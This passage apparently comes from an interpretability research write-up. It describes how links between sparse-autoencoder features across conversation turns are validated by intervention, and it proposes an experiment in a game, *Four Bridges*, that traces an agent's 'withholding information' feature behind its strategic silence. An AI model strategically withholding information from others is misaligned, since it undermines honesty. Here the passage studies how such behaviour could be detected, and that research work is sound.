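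To check the links, they added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature. They did this for the 40 strongest links between layers in each of 300 conversations, using three types of SAE, for 36,000 interventions in total. The sign of the change matched the prediction almost every time. The predicted and measured sizes matched less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and the match weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six. Some mismatch is inevitable because the formula includes the source's activation and divides by the length of the turn, while the intervention adds the same vector at every token.

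These checks test how one feature affects another in a fixed transcript. The model writes nothing new, so they can't show that the agent would have acted differently. In another test, Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt with 12 instructions and asked questions that each concerned one of them. The relevant instruction's share of the total attribution was always higher than it was for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. For example, a multiplication question raised the share of the instruction to show working from 6.2% to 7.0%.

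In *Four Bridges*, a researcher could start from a "withholding information" feature on the informed player's reply and look for links to the private message and the scoring rules, since a strategic feature should depend on both. The researcher could then weaken the linked feature in the private message and let the game continue. If the player then warned the others, the step found in the graph mattered to the agent's behaviour. If the player kept silent while the "withholding information" feature became less active, the link would be real but the silence would have another cause.
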